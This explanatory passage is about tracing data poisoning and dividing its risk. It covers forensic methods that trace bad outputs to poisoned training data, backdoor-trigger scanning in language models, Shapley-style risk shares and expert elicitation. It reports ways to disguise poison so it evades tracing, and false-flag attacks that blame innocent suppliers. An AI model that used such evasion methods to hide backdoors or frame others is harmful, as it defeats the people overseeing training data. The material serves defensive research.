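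A backdoor with a rare trigger is more like a distinctive word pattern than a fact, so it may be among the easier things to trace. But none of these tests included a planted attack. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

### Working back from a bad output

Investigators usually start with one incident, such as a loan that the model should have rejected. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, designed a method for this situation. It needs the model, the full training data and the input that produced the bad output. Because poison works as a group, the method searches for groups:

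1. It estimates how each training example affects the model's parameters, using the gradient that would make the model unsure about that example.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. It makes the model unlearn one cluster. A short round of extra training pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every answer on those examples, while keeping its behaviour on the rest.
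4. It tries the bad input again. If the model is at least as confident in the bad output as before, the unlearned cluster is innocent and drops out of the search.
5. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can no longer clear any cluster.

In one experiment on small photographs, the original model's average loss on the bad output was 0.09, equivalent to a probability of roughly 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster raised the probability of that output to about 98%, while unlearning the poison cut it to about 0.1%. The method can also handle duplicates, such as the bank's two wrong records, because identical examples have identical effects and fall into the same cluster.

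Shan and colleagues tested their method against six attacks on image and malware classifiers, with 1,000 incidents for each combination of attack and dataset. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was at least 98.4%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method found, was at least 96.8%. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for one of these attacks. On a larger dataset, the influence-function computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors, whereas the new method took 2 to 3.5 hours.

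The poisoned examples that the method missed were mostly harmless. In an attack on face recognition that used eyeglasses as the trigger, deleting the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02 points.

Even high precision can leave innocent people under suspicion. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a method with 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall will correctly flag 4,945 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. If those 25 came from different contributors, the investigator would have 25 innocent suspects.

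Shan and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. The table shows some of the results for a backdoor in a face recognition model.

| Evasion | Attack success rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Make poison resemble honest data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Add 10,000 harmless images between poison and honest data | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Split the poison into two separate groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

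Disguising the poison weakened the attack far more than it weakened the tracing. When the researchers disguised it further, the attack stopped working altogether. But the people who design a defence seldom devise the strongest attacks on it, and Shan and colleagues note that stronger attacks routinely break new defences in this field.

The researchers also tested the method on about 2,500 errors not caused by poisoning, some of them ordinary mistakes and others the result of manipulated inputs. It attributed none of them to poisoning. The researchers did not rule out a false flag, in which an attacker designs an input so that the method attributes the error to an innocent supplier.

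These results are much better than those for language models, but the tasks were easier. The largest training set had 2.6 million images, and the backdoor attacks on image classifiers poisoned 10% of the data by default. Souly and colleagues' largest model had a poison rate about 60,000 times lower. Nobody has shown that clustering can separate such a small group from billions of documents, or that unlearning each cluster would be computationally feasible.

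### Looking for a backdoor without the training data

A company that downloads a model usually has only its weights. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested in *ToxScreen* whether such a company could find a backdoor's hidden trigger. They fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

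The most successful method added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the misbehaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This test was easier than a real defender's task because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender couldn't be sure it was there, and a trigger made of two tokens from the same list would mean 576 million candidates. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They instead produced jailbreaks, strings that break down a model's safety training in general.

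False alarms were a serious problem, and their rate varied. In one backdoored model with 8 billion parameters, the median non-trigger token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first in that model, but a defender could not have distinguished it from the other tokens. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th.

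Hughes and colleagues reduced the false alarms by measuring how each candidate trigger affected the internal link between the input and the weights that control the behaviour. Planted triggers suppressed this link more than most jailbreaks did, so a cutoff removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. They also found that backdoors sometimes changed a model's score on the TruthfulQA benchmark by up to 10%. They measured this change against a clean version of the same model, which the defender in their scenario does not have.

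Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that triggers the misbehaviour. When Shan and colleagues adapted it for forensic work, precision and recall were above 90% for three simple backdoors. Both were zero for the eyeglasses and for an attack on a malware classifier, because the method found no trigger. Bullwinkel and co-authors (2026) extract poisoned examples from the weights of language models, which tend to memorise their training data. According to Hughes and colleagues, this approach assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, and does not extend to triggers whose position varies.

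When few models are poisoned, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags a clean model. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 models on a hub have backdoors, and that a scanner detects half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models. It will raise 50 true alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models will have a backdoor. A true alarm also would not prove that the backdoor came from the training data.

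### From output to culprit

Tracing a bad output to a person takes three steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | Common ways to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From output to example | The model, its training data and the bad output | Blaming related but harmless examples |
| From example to source | Records of who supplied each example and when | Missing records, or several suppliers of the same example |
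| From source to person | Account logs, payments, witnesses | Stolen passwords, shared accounts, honest mistakes |

All the attribution methods described here trace an output to training examples. They cannot trace an example to its source, because an example affects the model only through its content. Suppose two suppliers deliver the same forged loan record. Both copies have the same gradient, so an influence function gives them the same score, and a text search finds both. An investigator cannot tell from the model's weights which supplier wrote the record and which copied it in good faith.

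Tracing a training example to its source depends on what the developer recorded before training. OLMoTrace can show the web address of most pretraining documents. That identifies the website, but the website's owner may also be a victim if the poison was in a reader's comment. In federated learning, many organisations train a shared model on their own private data and send only updates to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a forensic method for this setting that looks for malicious participants instead of individual examples. The method works only if the server records which participant sent each update.

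Identifying the person responsible requires evidence from outside machine learning. If the bank traces the forged loans to one lender, the lender's system may show which employee's account entered them. But someone else might have used that account, or the employee might have copied the loans from a document without knowing it was forged. Bank statements, messages and interviews could help to establish who was responsible.

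Doubt also accumulates along the way. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that a batch of records caused the bad approvals, 90% sure that a certain lender supplied the batch if it did, and 60% sure that a certain employee forged it if both of those are true. The probability that the whole account is correct is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 51%

Even a perfect attribution method would raise the total only to 54%. Better records at the lender could raise it much more. Shan and colleagues therefore say that nobody should assign blame without an effective provenance tool, and that a person should confirm the finding before anyone acts on it.

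## Methods for dividing risk among components

A risk analyst divides losses that may happen in the future, whereas an investigator divides the blame for one that already has. Many of these possible losses require two failures at once. For example, a poisoned model that approves fraudulent loans costs the bank little if a separate check blocks the payments. If the payments go through, the loss can be attributed equally well to the data or to the deployment. A claim like McGraw's, that data account for 60% of the risk, can therefore be right under one rule for dividing risk and wrong under another.

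### Three shares of one loss

Suppose the bank's loan system has an expected loss of 100 a year, in thousands of dollars, which can arise in three ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data alone | The model rejects good customers | 20 |
| A deployment flaw alone | An outsider sends payments through an account with too many rights | 30 |
| Both together | The model approves fraudulent loans and nothing stops the payments | 50 |

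Perfect data would prevent the 20 and the shared 50, so data's removal share is 70%. Perfect deployment would prevent the 30 and the shared 50, so its removal share is 80%. The two shares add up to 150% because each includes all of the shared loss.

A component's residual share is the part of the total loss that would remain if every other component were perfect. With perfect deployment, the loss from poisoned data alone would remain, so data's residual share is 20%. Deployment's is 30%. These add up to 50% because neither includes the shared loss.

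The Shapley share averages over the orders in which the bank could fix the components. Fixing the data first removes 70. Fixing them after the deployment removes only 20, because the deployment work has already prevented the shared losses. Data's average is

(70 + 20)/2 = 45

Deployment's is (80 + 30)/2 = 55, and the two add up to 100.

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses it to divide risk among the actions of interacting agents, lists the four properties that make it unique: the shares add up to the total, components that always contribute equally get equal shares, a component that never contributes gets nothing, and each component's share of a combined risk is the sum of its shares of the separate risks. These properties are standards of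 fairness, so no test of the bank's system could show that half of the shared 50 belonged to the data.

Reliability engineers use several measures side by side. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes reduction worth, which assumes that a component always works, and achievement worth, which assumes that it has failed. Reduction worth is close to the removal share, while achievement worth measures how much losses would rise if a defence failed. Suppose poison currently reaches the bank's data in one year out of ten. If it did so every year, the losses that involve data would rise from 70 to 700, and the total from 100 to 730. A component with a good defence can have a small removal share and still be the one where losing that defence would add the most risk. Engineers have also adopted Shapley's rule, and *Operation comfort vs. the importance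 of system components* (2021) describes a version for parts that wear out gradually.

### Which share suits which decision

A manager choosing what to fix next needs the removal share, calculated for the system as it stands. Suppose that securing the data would cost 60 a year and save 70 if done alone, while securing the deployment would cost 40 and save 80 if done alone. Doing both would cost 100 and save 100. The bank does best by securing only the deployment, because the data work would then save only 20 more for its cost of 60. Data's Shapley share of 45 doesn't help with this decision, because the data work would save 70 if done first and 20 if done second.

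The residual share is useful to someone who must plan for the risk that remains after others have done their work. A regulator might ask whether strict controls on deployment could replace controls on data. In this example they could not, because a risk of 20 would remain. Data's share would then rise to 100%, even though the total risk had fallen by four-fifths. A rising data share can therefore result from reducing other risks.

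Shapley shares suit costs that must be divided in full, such as an insurance premium that a bank splits with its data broker. Even then, the broker could reasonably argue that whoever can prevent the shared losses most cheaply should pay for them.

All three measures assume perfect components, which are not available in practice. A filter that stops half of all poisoning attacks would save about 35. A filter that removes half of each attacker's documents might save almost nothing or almost everything. If a backdoor needs 250 documents, cutting an attacker's 1,000 documents to 500 leaves enough for the attack to work, but cutting 400 to 200 prevents it.

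### Splitting a component changes its neighbours' shares

Suppose an auditor divides "deployment" into permissions, which set what the system may do, and output checks, which review what it is about to do. The shared loss now needs three flaws: poisoned data, excessive permissions and a missing check. The loss of 30 needs only the excessive permissions. Shapley's rule splits the shared loss three ways:

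Data: 20 + 50/3 ≈ 36.7

Permissions: 30 + 50/3 ≈ 46.7

Output checks: 50/3 ≈ 16.7

Data's share has fallen from 45% to 37%, although the system is unchanged. If an auditor instead split "data" into collection and filtering, and every data-related loss required flaws in both, their joint share would rise to 53%. Data's removal and residual shares would stay at 70% and 20% in both cases.

Two Shapley shares are therefore comparable only if the analysts used the same list of components. The diagram by McGraw and colleagues has three data components and one learning algorithm, so using it would tend to give data a high share of any loss that requires all four to fail. An analyst can avoid this problem by first dividing the loss between data and deployment, then dividing deployment's 55 among its components, but someone still has to choose the groups.

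Logarithms offer another way out when every loss is a product of the same factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how AI helps criminals attack ordinary computer systems. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage. They took logarithms before computing the Shapley shares, which turns the product into a sum. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their success, the risk grows eightfold, and the shares are

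log 2/log 8 = 1/3 and log 4/log 8 = 2/3

Splitting the success factor into two steps that each double would leave its total share at two-thirds. None of the four factors was consistently the main driver across the nine models, and some had negative shares because the estimates for them fell. The method compares two states and cannot describe a perfect component, because the risk would fall to zero and zero has no logarithm. It also does not fit the bank's losses, which add up over separate paths.

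### Changing anything changes everything

Each component's share of the risk also assumes that the bank could perfect that component without changing the others. This holds in a pumping station, where an engineer can replace a valve without altering the pump, but not in a learned system, where new data produce a new model. In 2015, D. Sculley and co-authors at Google called this the "changing anything changes everything" principle.

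Removing one vulnerable field can make a model more vulnerable to manipulation of another. Suppose the loan model gives equal weight to salary and monthly spending, which carry nearly the same information. The bank discovers that applicants can forge salaries, so it drops that field and retrains the model. Retraining moves all the weight to spending, so an applicant who inflates spending by 10 points now raises the score by 10 instead of 5.

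McGraw and colleagues list this entanglement among their risks for raw data. In one of their examples, a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow. The fault could lie with photographs that paired wolves with snow, or with an algorithm that learned snow more easily than the animal's shape. Either photographs of wolves in every season or an algorithm that ignored backgrounds would fix it, so the data and the algorithm could each have a removal share of 100%. Similarly, forged records that ruin a mean barely move a median, so the damage depends on the estimator as well as the data. McGraw and colleagues call security an "emergent property of a system", which is a good reason to doubt that its parts have fixed shares of the risk.

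### Where adversarial examples come from

Dividing risk among components can be difficult even when researchers agree on the experimental results, as the dispute over adversarial examples shows. These are inputs altered to fool a model, and the changes can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers first attributed the problem to the model or to geometry, citing the large number of dimensions in an image, overfitting, or the nearly linear building blocks of neural networks.

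Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to the data instead. They proposed that ordinary photographs contain patterns that really do predict the label but are too fragile for people to use. A model trained for accuracy relies on any pattern that works, and an attacker can reverse the fragile ones with a tiny change. Their main experiment had four steps:

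1. They took a training photograph from CIFAR-10, say of a dog, and picked a category at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary model classified the photograph as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
4. After treating the whole training set this way, they trained a new model on it and tested that model on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

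To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. The new model still classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations were almost the only link between the training images and their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Recognisable features that leaked into the altered images could explain a little of the accuracy. In a harder version, the team assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs became cats, for example. The recognisable features then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the model still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

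In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one model but not other copies of it. A new model trained on these examples could not learn to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and that fragile features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Models trained on Nakkiran's kind of example scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing.

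Crawford's team then measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points. An alteration that also changed the copies' answers had exploited a pattern in the data, while one that hardly affected them had exploited a quirk of one model, which the researchers call a bug. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1 step out of 255, 51.4% of successful attacks were bugs. This fell to 32.3% at 3 steps, 10.4% at 5 and 0.1% at 8, so the data's share rose from about half to nearly all. The split also depends on the cut-off used to classify an attack as a bug. Other cut-offs gave bug rates of 23.1% and 64.3% for the weakest attack.

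Knowing the origin of an error does not settle which component should fix it. Ilyas and colleagues also built a version of the training set that kept mainly the robust features. The usual fix, adversarial training, leaves the original photographs alone and has the algorithm practise on attacked versions of them. Crawford's team compared the two:

| Training | Accuracy when pixels change by up to 3 steps | Up to 8 steps |
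|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, ordinary algorithm | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Altered data, ordinary algorithm | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary data, adversarial training | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Against the weaker attack, changing either the data or the algorithm prevents many of the same errors, so their removal shares overlap. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers needed an adversarially trained model to produce the altered data. They could not simply delete the fragile patterns from the photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of these patterns are closely tied to features that people recognise.

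Nobody had tampered with the original photographs, and the attack did not require it. An analyst who assigns adversarial examples to the "data" component therefore includes losses that better provenance and stricter suppliers would not reduce.

### Drawing the attack paths

The figures of 20, 30 and 50 in the bank example are invented. A real analyst would have to estimate them, starting with a list of the ways an attack could lead to a loss. Tan and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers a system's design, implementation and use, can help with the list, but they left measuring the risks to later work.

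A fault tree starts from the loss and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means every failure below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a break-in, and branches forwards according to whether each defence holds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at American nuclear power plants.

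Suppose that a fraudulent payment can leave the bank if someone has poisoned the model (probability 20%) or stolen an employee's account (30%), and if the payment check also fails (10%). If the three failures are independent, the probability of the loss is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 4.4%

Treating the two routes as independent, with probabilities of 2% and 3%, would give a combined risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%. This is too high because a working check blocks both routes at once. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) describes a general way to avoid this mistake by calculating the result once assuming that a part has failed and once assuming that it has not, then averaging the two results, weighted by the probability of each case.

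A full list of paths soon becomes unmanageable. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and attack method and got 560 scenarios for cyberattacks alone. They chose a few based on history and plausibility, and split each into steps small enough for an expert to judge. Finer steps are easier to estimate but can leave out routes that an expert thinking about the whole attack would have allowed for. An omitted path counts as zero risk, so participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts thought that many current models give only a lower bound on total risk. The estimated share due to data could be too high or too low, since the missing paths might belong to any component.

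### From ranges to a share

The analyst next estimates each step as a range. The table does this for forged loan records, with invented figures. The last column weights the best guess four times as heavily as each extreme:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6

| Input | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Access: chance that the records get in | 5% | 20% | 65% | 25% |
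| Success: chance that the attack then works | 10% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $4 million | $19 million | $6 million |

Multiplying the best guesses gives an expected loss of $96,000 a year, while multiplying the averages gives $300,000, which is the better figure if the inputs are independent. The best guesses leave out the small chance that the risk is much greater than it seems.

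To see the whole range, the analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. Doing the same for every path gives a data share for each draw, but there are two ways to summarise the shares. Suppose there are only two equally likely draws. In one, data account for 10 of a total loss of 100, and in the other for 300 of 400. The average of the two shares is

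(10% + 75%)/2 = 42.5%

while data's share of the average loss is 310/500 = 62%. The second figure fits the definition of risk as expected loss, and the severe draw dominates it.

Ignoring links between inputs can also distort a risk estimate. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the analyst thinks the bank is equally likely to guard its data well or badly. Each step succeeds 10% of the time if the data is well guarded and 90% of the time if it is not. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the correct figure is (1% + 81%)/2 = 41%. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be linked, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence. Murray and colleagues reduced the problem in their cyberattack models by drawing all the inputs for a given run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates are used together.

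A sensitivity test shows which input's uncertainty affects the result most. The table below shows how the result changes when each input in turn goes from its lowest to its highest value while the others stay at their averages.

| Input varied | Expected loss at lowest value | At highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | $60,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Access | $60,000 | $780,000 |
| Success | $75,000 | $525,000 |
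| Loss per attack | $50,000 | $950,000 |

Laboratory experiments measure attack success, which matters least with these figures, so the bank would learn more from studying its likely attackers and possible losses than from another poisoning experiment. In the models by Murray and colleagues, however, all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so knowing any one exactly would have left most of the uncertainty.

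### Asking experts for numbers

Where no records exist, people have to estimate the ranges. Murray and colleagues used a structured method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then revise their estimates alone, and the organisers combine the results. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the extremes.

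The method is slow. The team studying cyberattacks approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part, and each had to give 50 estimates per round for a single model. The answers also varied in quality. One expert, asked how far AI would raise a quantity, gave a figure a third of the starting value, and another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to recent, well-publicised failures, which could easily inflate estimates for a much-discussed attack such as data poisoning.

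The team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. For the one risk model that people had also estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's, so close agreement on most inputs is weak evidence that the totals agree.

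New evidence can correct an expert's estimate without replacing it. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 20%, with as much confidence as if they had seen 2 successes in 10 trials. The bank's own testers then succeed in 3 of 30 attempts. A simple Bayesian update pools the two:

(2 + 3)/(10 + 30) = 12.5%

### How far anyone has checked the models

Modellers usually test a risk model by comparing its forecasts with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk modellers cannot yet do this, because they mostly model catastrophes that have not occurred, and the records of lesser incidents are poor.

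Published checks are much smaller. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that one careful reviewer could spot planted errors, but it does not show that the other nine estimates were right. The researchers also compared the language model's estimates based on two benchmarks of hacking ability and found that the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Accurate estimates need this consistency, but consistently wrong estimates would also pass the test.

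Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the Shapley ranking of a model's inputs stays the same when the estimates come from different experts. A stable ranking would show that the model is coherent, though not that it is accurate. That may be enough for some decisions. For example, two models' estimates of the bank's total losses could differ tenfold, but both could still imply that output checks would prevent more losses than data filters.

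The components of data poisoning risk are easier to check separately than those of most other risks in these models, because experiments can test estimates of attack success and supply-chain measurements can test estimates of attacker access. The estimated number of attempts is harder to check.

### Attackers who change route

Fault trees come from the study of equipment, and a valve does not look for another way to fail after an engineer repairs it. An attacker may. Suppose a gang attacks the bank every year and always takes the most profitable of three routes:

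| Route | Expected loss if the gang uses it |
|---|---|
| Forged training records | 100 |
| False documents in the assistant's store | 90 |
| Stolen passwords | 70 |

The gang always forges training records, so all of the losses in the bank's incident log would fall under training data. If the bank fully secured those data, the gang would switch to false documents and the loss would fall only from 100 to 90. The removal share of training data is therefore 10%. Its residual share is 100%, because closing the other two routes would not reduce the loss. Its Shapley share, which averages over the six orders in which the bank could close the routes, is 43%.

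Removal shares exceed residual shares when a loss requires several flaws together, as in the bank's shared loss of 50. Here residual shares exceed removal shares, because each flaw is enough to cause the loss on its own. If the documents also count as data, making all the data perfect would reduce the loss to 70, and data's removal share would be 30%.

Some real attackers know only one method, and others give up when the next one costs too much. If half of such gangs gave up after losing access to the training data, the expected loss would fall to 45, and the removal share of training data would be 55% instead of 10%. Estimating this share therefore requires a figure for how many attackers switch methods, which is harder to observe than how many attack.

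Most current models leave out how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Jackson and colleagues describe them as snapshots of a likely attack on a defender who does not adapt. Attackers already change their methods within a few years. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, now increasingly just steals them. Modellers could simulate how each side responds to the other, but every response adds inputs to estimate. Alternatively, they could keep the models simple and revise them often.

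A defender can also look for controls, alone or in combination, that cover every attack route. Matsuoka identifies such combinations for AI agents and finds that neither scanning a model for backdoors nor filtering its prompts is enough alone, because each leaves other routes open. For the bank, a payment limit that neither the model nor its users could change would reduce the loss from all three routes. An analyst who listed only training data, documents and passwords as components would have nowhere to record this benefit.
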